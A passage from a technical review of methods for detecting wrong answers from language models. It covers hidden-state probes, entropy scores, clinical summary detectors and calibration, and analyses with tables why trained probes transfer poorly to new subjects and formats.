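1. Compute how much more probable the model finds its chosen answer than the alternative, using length-normalised log-probabilities.
2. Neutralise one keyword at a time by replacing its input vectors with an average vector, and measure how far this preference moves.
3. Remove an influential keyword from the question and repeat the measurements on the remaining ones.
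4. Give all the measurements to a classifier trained on graded answers.

The classifier learns to distinguish two patterns. If the original answer was wrong, removing the misleading keyword can make the model prefer the right answer, and that preference then depends strongly on the remaining clue. If the original answer was right, removing the clue that supported it tends to leave the model without a clear preference.

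The team trained the detector on ScientistQA, a set of questions about scientists, then tested it without retraining on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The new questions are built the same way, each with two candidates. The table compares the detector with three others that use the model's internal representations, all on Llama 3.1 (8B). SAPLMA is the early hidden-state classifier by Azaria and Mitchell.

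| Detector | Scientists | Athletes, musicians and buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword perturbation | 0.794 | 0.931 |
| "Aiersilan-style" detector | 0.646 | 0.753 |
| SAPLMA | 0.657 | 0.612 |
| ICR Probe | 0.569 | 0.563 |

An AUROC of 0.931 on unseen subjects is impressive, but it doesn't show that changing the subject improved detection. Two of the four detectors scored higher on the new questions, so errors there may be easier to spot. The researchers used generative AI to write examples for the new set and then filtered them, which could have made the questions more uniform. Measuring how much performance is lost when the subject changes would require a second detector trained on athletes, musicians and buildings.

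The three other detectors don't show the usual large drop either, partly because their scores were already low. SAPLMA fell by 0.05 from 0.66. The comparison is therefore better evidence that keyword perturbation works well on this kind of question than that hidden-state probes fail on new subjects.

The detector also scored 0.949 on TriviaQA and 0.919 on DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage. These scores come from the study's ordinary benchmark comparison, not the frozen-detector test, so they are not evidence that a detector trained on trivia works on DROP.

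Keyword perturbation needs an alternative answer to compare with the chosen one, and for open-ended questions another language model has to supply it. It also needs many passes through the model per question. Using attention to select which keywords to test reduced the computation and still gave an AUROC of 0.922 on the new subjects. On GSM8K, the method's AUROC was only 0.747, lower than the Aiersilan-style detector's 0.806.

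### Entropy also varies by subject

A score that uses no training data can't be fitted to the wrong subject, but it can still work better in some subjects than in others. In tests by Srey and colleagues, leaving out the first biographies, the AUROC of mean token entropy for Qwen ranged from 0.57 on events to 0.76 on films. Llama's lowest and highest scores were on the same two subjects, at 0.59 and 0.73. Gemma's ranged from 0.52 on books to 0.72 on inventions, but the 0.52 is uncertain because only about 29 of Gemma's claims about books were false.

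*When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (2025) found a similar spread on multiple-choice questions. The entropy of the model's answer had an AUROC of 0.73 in biology but only 0.55 in mathematics. Both subjects used the same answer format, so the format cannot account for the difference. In a product that covers both subjects, a warning based on entropy would be useful in biology and nearly worthless in mathematics, and averaging the two AUROCs would hide this.

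The choice of subjects in an average can also make a probe look better or worse than its alternatives. On Qwen's claims about events, for example, the biography probe and mean token entropy were both of little use, and semantic entropy reached only 0.62. An operator with many such questions would gain little by replacing the probe with mean token entropy.

### Standard scores on clinical summaries

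In medicine, *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) compared its own method with eight general-purpose ones on summaries of hospital stays, 100 written by doctors and 100 by language models. Two medical experts had marked every passage that the patient's hospital record did not support.

This comparison changes the task as well as the subject. The detector has to find unsupported words in a finished text, which the model under test may not have written. A statement can also be true but unsupported if the doctor knew something that is not in the record.

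None of the eight methods was designed for this, so the team adapted them. For semantic entropy, they had a model explain each sentence of the summary ten times and measured how much the explanations differed in meaning. Every word in a sentence therefore gets its score from the same explanations, even if only a single number is unsupported. They also adapted semantic entropy probes, classifiers that predict semantic entropy from hidden states. These were trained to predict the sentence scores, so unlike a correctness probe, they were not trained on the experts' labels.

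The team's own method, Reverse Probing, runs the summary through the model twice, once with the hospital record and once without. It measures how the probabilities, hidden states and attention change, and trains a classifier on the experts' labels. The table gives AUROCs for two models with medical training.

| Method | Doctors' summaries, BioMistral (7B) | Doctors' summaries, OpenBioLLM (8B) | Generated summaries, BioMistral (7B) | Generated summaries, OpenBioLLM (8B) |
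|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy, adapted | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy probes, adapted | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Reverse Probing, logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Reverse Probing, decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Token entropy did about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse. This is a reason not to use it unchanged on clinical text, but it doesn't show that entropy fails on medical questions. The model's uncertainty about the next word of a doctor's sentence differs from its uncertainty about its own answer. Farquhar and colleagues included life-science questions among their five datasets, and the model wrote those answers itself.

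Reverse Probing was both trained and tested on clinical summaries, so its results don't show that trained detectors transfer to medicine. It had labels and was compared with other methods, most of which had no labels. It also has the advantage of comparing the two passes, which directly measures whether the hospital record makes each word more likely. Training an ordinary hidden-state probe on the same annotations would be a fairer test of how much the labels alone help.

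Because unsupported words are rare, Xiao and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged words that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported words that the detector flags. Random scoring gives an area equal to the share of unsupported words, about 0.07 for the doctors' summaries. With BioMistral, Reverse Probing reached 0.55 on these summaries, and the best of the eight adapted methods reached 0.13. Reverse Probing reached 0.60 with the general-purpose Mistral model of the same size, so medical training did not make a model's signals more useful.

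The sample is small, even though it contains thousands of words. Each dataset has 100 summaries, of which the team held out 20% for testing. Doctor-written summaries average 2.86 unsupported passages each and model-written ones average 1.14, so 20 summaries would contain about 57 or 23 such passages, respectively.

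## Why training on one subject limits transfer

A probe learns whatever pattern separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data. On another subject, that pattern may be missing or may even accompany wrong answers. There are five plausible explanations: the probe learned which topics are hard, it learned a format or wording, the model represents correctness differently from task to task, the base rate of right answers changed, or a few hundred labels were too few to determine the weights. Several can apply at once, and it helps to tell them apart because a small set of graded answers can fix only some of them.

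### The probe learns which topics are hard

Suppose the training data contain 100 questions on each of two topics, and the model gets 90 right on the first and 30 on the second. A probe that recognises the topic and nothing else gives every answer on the first topic a score of 0.9 and every answer on the second 0.3. The 120 correct answers and 80 wrong ones form 9,600 pairs:

- In 6,300 pairs, the correct answer is on the easy topic and the wrong one on the hard topic, so the order is right.
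- In 3,000 pairs, both answers are on the same topic, so they tie and count half.
- In 300 pairs, the correct answer is on the hard topic and the wrong one on the easy topic, so the order is wrong.

The AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) ÷ 9,600, or 0.81. Within each topic, all the scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The probe is also perfectly calibrated on these 200 answers, so its ECE would not reveal the problem.

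On a third topic, this probe's scores depend only on which training topic the new hidden states resemble. It might score every answer 0.9, whether right or wrong. A probe can also learn to recognize topics instead of correctness from a single dataset, such as a trivia set that mixes questions about famous films and obscure rivers.

Computing the AUROC separately for each topic shows whether the probe relies on differences in accuracy between topics. Another check is to compare the probe with a baseline that scores each answer by its topic's accuracy in the training data. If the baseline's AUROC is 0.81 and the probe's is 0.83, the probe has learned little beyond which topics the model tends to answer correctly.

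In the two-model comparison mentioned earlier, Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from general difficulty. Models A and B had the same architecture and 12 billion parameters each. Model A was pre-trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and Model B on one copy plus a larger, lower-quality collection of web text. The team trained P(IK) for each model on trivia, then examined the test questions that only one model answered correctly.

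| Average P(IK) | 650 questions only A gets right | 826 questions only B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the set of questions it could answer, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. These differences are small, but if P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have their higher average on the same set.

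In a second experiment, the team trained each model to predict the other's successes as well as its own. The AUROC for predicting A's successes was 0.863 starting from either model. For B's successes, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. Most of what P(IK) learned was therefore also available to the other model. Both models may have learned which questions are generally difficult. But they also shared training data and got many of the same questions right, so each may have used its own knowledge to predict what the other knew.

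Probes applied after the answer can do more than recognise hard questions. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* sampled 30 answers to each question from a Mistral model and picked the one with the highest probe score. This improved accuracy on all three tasks tested. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question where the model's sampled answers didn't favour the right one. A probe that depended only on the question would have scored all 30 answers the same, so these probes must also have used information about the answer. But they were trained and tested on the same task, so the result doesn't show that this information transfers to other tasks.

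### The probe learns format or wording

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether probes that distinguish true statements from false ones still work on statements containing "not". They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a 60-layer LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. The training statements were short and almost all affirmative, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and covered subjects including animals, cities and chemical elements. They tested the probes on a subject left out of training, first using its original statements and then negated versions of some of them. About half the statements in each negated set were true, so guessing would have an accuracy of about 0.50.

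| Test statements (accuracy) | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Scientific facts, negated | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Companies | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Companies, negated | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The probes transferred to a new subject but not to a new wording. Five of the six results on negated statements are below chance. A probe that ignored "not" entirely would get a negated fact wrong whenever it had got the original right, so its accuracy on the negated facts would be about 0.18. The five results lie between 0.18 and chance, so negation affected the scores, but too weakly or in the wrong way.

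When the training data also included the original statements on the tested subject and negated statements on the other subject, accuracy on the negated sets rose only to between 0.53 and 0.63. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned a feature that coincides with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. They compare this to an image classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them and then mistakes a cow on sand for a camel.

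Some researchers argue that supervised training makes it hard to keep a probe from learning properties that often accompany truth. The training requires statements whose truth nobody disputes, and these tend to be widely believed, easy to verify and written in the style of an encyclopedia. A probe that detects any of these properties along with truth would do well on the available test data, and more labels of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

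These experiments used statements written for the purpose, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own answers. But a probe trained on those answers could learn a similar shortcut. If most of the correct answers in a yes-or-no dataset were "yes", a probe could score well by recognising that word, which wouldn't help when the answer was a name. This may partly explain why the performance of Srey and colleagues' hidden-state probes fell far more when the answer format changed than when only the dataset did.

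Later work partly addresses the problem of negation. *Truth Is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports that truth can be read from a two-dimensional part of the hidden state whether or not the statement is negated, and that a classifier built on this idea separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) argues that this finding depends on the layer chosen, which it places at a transitional stage in the model's processing. Success or failure on negated statements at one layer therefore doesn't establish the same result at every layer.

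The most direct test for this shortcut is to change the form of the questions while keeping the facts fixed. Researchers can turn multiple-choice questions into open ones, or reword a question so that the right answer changes from "yes" to "no", then have the model answer again and grade the new answers. If the original probe's AUROC drops on the new form but a probe retrained on that form does well, the original probe had learned something about the form.

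### The model represents correctness differently across tasks

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and its score measures how far a hidden state lies along that direction. If one direction separated right from wrong answers in every subject, a probe that found it would work in all of them. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found evidence for something similar in *The Geometry of Truth*. True and false statements separated linearly in hidden states, along a direction that generalised across topics and sentence structures.

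The feature a probe detects may be narrower than truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes it as consistency with most examples in the training data, and as generally robust for simple facts that occur often. Even a direction shared across subjects could mark a popular misconception as true.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* tested transfer on the models' own answers, using ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics, film roles, sentiment analysis and common-sense reasoning. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each test dataset, the researchers chose the best layer and token position, then trained probes at that layer and position on each of the other datasets.

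Most of the resulting AUROCs were above 0.5, but that doesn't by itself show a shared signal, because the study counted any AUROC below 0.5 as its mirror image. A probe that ranked answers backwards with an AUROC of 0.30 therefore counted as 0.70. This is a reasonable way to look for a shared direction, but it overstates how useful the probes would be to an operator who didn't know whether a high score meant a right or a wrong answer.

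The researchers then compared the transferred probes with the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer, a score that needs no training. A logit is the number a model computes for a token before converting it to a probability. The transferred probes rarely did better than this score. The researchers conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness instead of a universal one. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts.

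The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. A probe and the logits could contain the same information because both reflect a general confidence signal, which would still be shared. The result does show that the transferred probes had little practical value, since the logits were already available.

Other studies compare the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found values below 0.5 for most pairs of probes trained on different tasks, and it found successful transfer only between probes with similar directions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions from grade-school science questions, high-school biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. No pair had a similarity above 0.31, and most were between -0.17 and 0.17.

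Low cosine similarity between two probes' directions can also come from too little data. Suppose two probes estimate the same true direction, but each estimate adds random noise. If the noise is as long as the true direction, the expected similarity is about 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. If it is twice as long, the similarity is about 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. A fair comparison should include two probes trained on separate halves of the same dataset. If their similarity is also 0.2, a similarity of 0.2 between probes trained on different datasets is not evidence that the model uses a different representation for each dataset.

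In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that hidden states contain both general and subject-specific directions, which could reconcile the two sides. Linear probes transferred well across most kinds of truth they tested, which included empirical, logical and ethical statements, but failed on two kinds of lying, one of them sycophantic. Probes trained on all the kinds together still performed strongly.

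Poor transfer between two subjects doesn't prove that they have no direction in common. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is a weak sign of correctness in both law and medicine, a second is a strong sign in law alone, and a third is a strong sign in medicine alone. A probe trained on law relies mostly on the second entry because it is the better predictor there. That entry is useless in medicine, so the probe transfers poorly even though the first entry carries some signal in both subjects.

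*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 open models and found that common probing methods failed to give a reliable, transferable direction and sometimes did worse than prompting the model. It also found that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically, with a separate signal for statements that are neither. A probe trained only on true and false examples therefore cannot be relied on to handle such statements.

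The relevant signal may also depend on how well the model knows the subject. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* distinguishes two signals, one that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and one that depends on patterns within the answer. The first was more common for popular subjects and had higher accuracy, while the second was more common for less popular ones. If a probe trained on famous people learned mainly the first signal, it could do badly on obscure people even with the same task and format. This consequence for transfer is an inference from the study's findings.

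To test whether two subjects have different representations, one can train a linear probe on each subject and a third on both, using the same format and plenty of labels. If the joint probe matches each separate probe on its own subject, one direction is enough for both. If it does clearly worse on either, the subjects probably need different directions.

### The base rate changes

A probe's calibration depends on how often the model was right in the training data. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% on the training subject to 40% on a new one, while the hidden states of right answers, as a group, look the same as before, and so do those of wrong answers. Each score then needs a correction to its odds, where the odds of a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p):

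new odds = old odds × (odds of new base rate ÷ odds of old base rate)

The old base rate has odds of 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4, and the new one has odds of 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67, so the correction divides all odds by 6. A score of 0.80 should therefore become 0.40, since its odds fall from 4 to 0.67. Similarly, 0.95 becomes 0.76 and 0.50 becomes 0.14. To give out only answers with at least an 80% chance of being right, an operator would have to raise the threshold on the old scores from 0.80 to 0.96.

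Dividing all the odds by the same number preserves their order, so the AUROC within the new subject doesn't change. The correction subtracts ln 6 (about 1.79) from the log-odds, which Platt scaling can do but temperature scaling cannot.

Accuracy can also fall without making the scores wrong. A probe might correctly give 0.9 to answers about well-known people and 0.2 to answers about obscure ones. If six in seven questions concern well-known people, the model's accuracy is 80%. If only two in seven do, it is 40%, but 0.9 and 0.2 are still the right scores, and dividing their odds by 6 would make them wrong. The correction is therefore right only if the mix of right and wrong answers is the only thing that changed.

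Graded answers from the new subject can distinguish these cases. If the base rate is the only problem, the AUROC stays the same and the best-fitting shift in log-odds is close to the formula's value, here −1.79. If the scores are already calibrated, the best shift is close to zero. If the AUROC has dropped, something else is also wrong. After training on trivia, Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) gave uniformly low scores on the missing-word task, which a base-rate problem could cause, but its AUROC there was also poor.

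Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested how thresholds transfer between datasets with very different error rates. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each answered 50 questions from three datasets. Six detection methods, none of them a probe of the kind described here, scored the answers. For each dataset, Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1, which here combines precision and recall in flagging wrong answers:

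F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives the average F1 over the six methods. The last row shows the F1 of a detector that flags every answer, calculated from the error rates.

| Threshold chosen on | ARC-Challenge (2.5% wrong) | Natural Questions (74% wrong) | TruthfulQA (93% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
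| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Flag every answer | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Thresholds chosen on either of the two datasets with many errors score well on the other and very poorly on ARC-Challenge. Flagging every answer gives nearly the same pattern, so the high scores are almost no evidence of how well the detectors work. Oddly, a threshold chosen for its F1 on TruthfulQA gets 0.85 there, when flagging every answer would get 0.96.

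*HalluScan* labels ARC-Challenge "commonsense" and TruthfulQA "scientific", although ARC-Challenge consists of grade-school science questions and TruthfulQA is about misconceptions. Three of the four models made no errors on ARC-Challenge and the fourth made five, which is hard to believe for such small models. The automated answer matching may have accepted wrong answers. The experiment illustrates why a threshold chosen at one error rate can be useless at another, but it is weak evidence about how subjects differ.

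### A few hundred labels cannot determine thousands of weights

When a probe with 4,096 weights is trained on 256 graded answers, some entries of the hidden state will correlate with the labels by chance. If all 4,096 entries were independent of each other and unrelated to the labels, the best of them would typically still have a correlation of about 0.24 with the labels. On the training answers, that entry alone would have an AUROC of about 0.64.

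Chance matches of this kind do not explain why a probe works on one subject and fails on another. They help no more on held-out questions from the same source than on questions from other sources, so they lower the probe's results on both.

A pattern that holds throughout the training subject can limit transfer without affecting test results on that subject. Suppose two entries of the hidden state are always equal in the training subject. A probe can put all its weight on the first, all on the second, or half on each, and its scores there will be identical. If only the first entry tracks correctness in a new subject, the three probes will perform very differently on it, and no test on the training subject could have shown which to choose. More labels from the training subject don't help while the two entries remain equal.

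Vaddi and Vaddi had an extreme version of this problem, with 1,000 questions per subject and at least 322,000 neurons to choose from. They retrained each classifier with five random seeds, then compared pairs of classifiers by dividing the number of neurons both had selected by the number either had selected. The average was 0.467, which means that two sets of equal size would share about 64% of their neurons.

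The researchers take this moderate agreement as a sign that the neurons reflect a real signal. But if retraining on the same subject replaces about a third of the selected neurons, some difference between those selected for law and for finance is to be expected. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports that probes for different tasks share almost no inputs. Comparing probes retrained on the same task would make that finding easier to interpret.

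Srey and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally transferred worse between benchmarks than linear probes did. They suggest that larger classifiers learn patterns specific to a dataset, which fits the idea that extra weights give a classifier more ways to fit its training data.

Plotting the matched and shifted AUROC against the number of training labels helps distinguish these problems. If both rise, the probe needs more labels. If the matched AUROC rises and the shifted one stays flat, more labels from the same source are unlikely to help. Training several probes on random subsets of the training data and comparing their scores on the new subject also helps. Probes that agree on the training subject but not on the new one have weights that the training data did not determine.

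### Effects on ranking and calibration

Of the five explanations, only a change in the base rate can damage calibration without changing the ranking of answers within a subject. The other four change that ranking, and a correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot repair it.

| Explanation | Ranking within the new subject | Calibration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic difficulty | Worse | Usually worse | The mechanism is clear, but its share of transfer losses is unknown |
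| Format or wording | Worse, sometimes reversed | Usually worse | Direct for true and false statements, indirect for a model's own answers |
| Different representations | Worse | Usually worse | Disputed, since general and specific directions may coexist |
| Base rate | Unchanged if nothing else changes | Worse | Follows from arithmetic |
| Too few labels | Worse | Usually worse | Plausible, but no clear measurement of its effect on transfer |

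A change in the base rate can still cause a system that handles several subjects to rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose a probe's scores are calibrated on trivia, where the model is right 80% of the time, and the system applies the same probe to law, where the model is right 40% of the time. A law answer scored 0.80 then has only a 40% chance of being right, but it ranks above a trivia answer scored 0.60, which has a 60% chance.

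How much each explanation contributes to an observed loss is mostly conjecture. Vaddi and Vaddi's subjects differ in topic, format and task at once, so their results fit several explanations equally well. Srey and colleagues held the answer format fixed in some comparisons, but the questions, difficulty and base rate could still change. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* varied task difficulty within fixed domains and found truth probes more fragile than earlier work had assumed. A drop between trivia and law could therefore come partly from harder questions, even if the model represents correctness the same way in both.

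### Why entropy and P(True) can still fail

Entropy and zero-shot P(True) are not trained on graded answers, so they cannot learn that one topic is easy or that "yes" is usually right in a particular dataset. Their performance still varies by subject, but for other reasons.

Semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats, so it will do worse in a subject where most errors are learned misconceptions than in one where most are guesses.

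*HalluScan* reports that semantic entropy tended to be lower for wrong answers than for correct ones on its small models, and suggests that the models converged on common misconceptions when they were wrong. Its results do not support that explanation well. Before Cherif reversed the scores, semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.55 on TruthfulQA, the dataset about misconceptions, so wrong answers tended to have slightly higher entropy there. The AUROC was 0.30 on ARC-Challenge, where only five answers counted as wrong.

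P(True) depends on what the model learned in its own training, which may include other shortcuts, such as judging familiar statements to be true. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, P(True) for the instruction-tuned Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.66 on trivia, 0.48 on mathematics and 0.45 on Winobias, a set of sentences that tests for gender stereotypes. Probes trained on each task and applied to the exact answer reached 0.85, 0.92 and 0.92, so the hidden states contained information about correctness that P(True) did not reflect.

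A change in the base rate also affects these scores once an operator attaches a probability or a threshold to them. Suppose answers with a semantic entropy of 0 are right 95% of the time in a subject where the model's accuracy is 80%. By the formula above, such answers would be right only 76% of the time in a subject where its accuracy is 40%.

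## Making a trained probe usable on new subjects

Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) ranked answers to unseen mathematics problems better when trained on four tasks than on trivia alone. One remedy is therefore to train on more varied data, but this requires graded answers from many sources. Other methods train the probe without correctness labels, fine-tune the language model itself, or correct the scores afterwards using a few graded answers from the new subject.

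### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, looked for a single linear probe that could separate right answers from wrong ones in any task. They trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on eight datasets from three other kinds: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. The procedure has four steps:

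1. Take up to 800 examples from each training dataset, including both right and wrong answers.
2. Train a separate small probe on the output of each attention head at the last token. The main model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, has 1,024 heads.
3. For each dataset, keep the heads whose probes did best on validation examples. One or two per dataset usually worked best.
4. Join the outputs of the chosen heads into one long vector and train the final probe on all the data.

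The final probe was either a logistic regression or a simpler "mass mean" probe, whose weights are the average vector for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy on the eight test datasets, where guessing gets 50%.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Mass mean |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
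| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The probe trained on TruthfulQA alone had an accuracy of 82% on TruthfulQA but was close to chance on other datasets. Training on a variety of datasets recovered much of the loss, and variety mattered more than the number of examples. Training on ten examples from each dataset, about 410 in total, worked about as well as training on 800 from each.

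With the 41 datasets, the mass-mean probe beat the better of two untrained methods by 6 points for the main model, 13 for a Mistral model and only 1 for the larger Llama 2 model. The two methods were asking the model for a verdict and using the answer's probability.

These figures are accuracies at a fixed cut-off, so they depend on both ranking and calibration. The researchers also supplied the answers themselves, using wrong options from multiple-choice questions and false answers written by GPT models. On XSum, a set of news summaries, the logistic regression's accuracy rose from 66% to 90% once training included XSum examples. The regression may have learned to recognise how the false summaries were written, which wouldn't help it detect a model's own mistakes.

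*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an "uncertainty head", a small transformer with about 10 million parameters that runs alongside an unchanged language model. Its inputs are the attention weights from each token to the few tokens before it and the largest next-token probabilities. The researchers trained it on claims from biographies the models had written, using GPT-4o to grade the claims, then tested it on seven other subjects.

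The metric is the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scores would get an area equal to the share of claims that are unsupported. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B. SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's hidden-state classifier, was also trained on the biographies.

| Claims about | Random | Mean token entropy | SAPLMA | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (training subject) | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
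| Cities | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The uncertainty head beat entropy on every subject, and even the hidden-state classifier beat entropy on six of the seven new ones. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with entropy beating a biography-trained probe on seven of eight other sets. One likely reason is that their probe was trained on only 256 labelled claims. The largest biography set here came from 3,300 prompts, which is roughly 78,000 claims if each text had about 24, the average in the test sets. Grading may also have mattered, because GPT-4o graded every subject here by the same procedure, while the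 other study's grading rules changed between sets. The models and measures differed too, so the cause remains uncertain.

Adding the other subjects to the training data, always leaving out the one being tested, barely helped, raising the average over the seven subjects from 0.444 to 0.450. Liu and colleagues did find gains from variety, possibly because their datasets differed in task and format, while these subjects all involved short texts about famous things. Variety may help most when it covers the formats and tasks that users will bring. Using an input that transfers well, such as the internal variance that Srey, Wu and colleagues tested, is another way to prepare for a new format.

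Data from the intended use is better still. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes to detect answers that retrieved documents don't support. Across four models, probes trained on 15,090 labelled examples with retrieved documents had an AUROC 0.08 to 0.21 higher than probes trained on at least 100,000 ordinary question-answering examples without documents. The training runs also differed in layer and numerical precision, though.

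### Predicting semantic entropy instead of correctness

A probe can also learn to predict how much the model's answers would vary in meaning. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained one in five steps:

1. Generate a greedy answer to each training question and store a hidden state, either at the last token of the question or near the end of the answer.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their discrete semantic entropy.
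3. Choose a cut-off that divides the entropies into a low group and a high group, with the values in each group as close as possible to their group's average.
4. Label each question "high" or "low".
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state.

Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 1.09 and 1.61 nats. Splitting them between 0.50 and 1.09 gives the smallest total squared distance from the group averages, 0.26, compared with 0.63 for the next best split. The first three questions are therefore "low" and the last two "high".

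After training, the probe's predicted probability of "high" is the uncertainty score. Computing it requires no extra samples, and nobody has to grade answers at any stage.

The researchers compared these probes with ordinary correctness probes on TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open, using training sets of the same size. In matched tests, the two kinds performed about equally well. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the difference in average AUROC ranged from 0.02 in favour of the correctness probes to 0.03 in favour of the semantic entropy probes.

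In the shifted tests, each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other three. The semantic entropy probes now had the higher AUROC in all six combinations. Their lead was 0.105 for Mistral 7B, 0.099 for Phi-3 Mini, 0.077 for Llama 2 7B, and between 0.022 and 0.079 for the 70-billion-parameter models. With Llama 2 7B, the lead was especially large on BioASQ, the only dataset with many yes-or-no questions, so part of the advantage may come from working better when the question format changes.

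Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to predict from hidden states than correctness is, because entropy is a property of the model while correctness depends on outside facts. Their probes did predict entropy more accurately than the correctness probes predicted correctness. But entropy probes can use shortcuts too. Yes-or-no questions tend to have low entropy because they allow fewer different meanings, so a probe can do well on BioASQ partly by recognising the question type.

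On new tasks, the sampling methods (semantic entropy itself, naive entropy and P(True) with examples) still did better than the probes, but they require ten extra answers per question. The article shows the size of this gap only in charts. The probes are trained to predict semantic entropy, so they are also weak at detecting errors that the model repeats.

The greatest practical advantage may be that an operator can train the probe on questions from the new subject without knowing their answers, so that the training and test subjects match. With 2,000 questions, the number the study used for short answers, the operator samples 20,000 answers once, and new questions then need no extra samples.

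### Fine-tuning the model to judge its answers

The probes above leave the language model unchanged. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, tested whether changing its internal features gives better confidence scores. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

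W′ = W + s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scale, and training changes only A and B. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At the study's rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they add only 65,536 trainable weights.

The strongest version kept the question format of P(True) and trained the LoRA weights on graded examples so that the probability of "yes" matched the grades. Adding a penalty for drifting from the model's original predictions lowered the average ECE from 0.30 to 0.11.

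The main models trained on about 20,000 examples from 16 datasets. In a separate experiment on MMLU questions with the answer options removed, about 1,000 examples were enough to beat the zero-shot P(True) and sampling baselines, and adding more data helped less after about 5,000. For comparison, the researchers trained a small network on the unchanged last layer. It beat the baselines on multiple-choice questions, but doing well on open-ended questions required LoRA and the written question.

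Kapoor and colleagues tested several kinds of shift:

- **Subject.** The training data contained almost no social science, but the fine-tuned models did about as well on MMLU's social science questions as on its other subjects.
- **Format.** Models trained on multiple-choice MMLU questions still worked on open-ended ones, and did better there than a frozen probe trained on open-ended questions. A frozen probe trained on multiple choice did not transfer well.
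- **Questions without a known answer.** Fine-tuned models gave these lower confidence than zero-shot P(True) did.
- **Code.** The training data contained no programming tasks, so 62 easy problems tested a change of subject, format and task together.

The table gives the results on code.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, zero-shot P(True) | AUROC, fine-tuned | ECE, zero-shot P(True) | ECE, fine-tuned |
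|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 3% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Mistral (7B) | 27% | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
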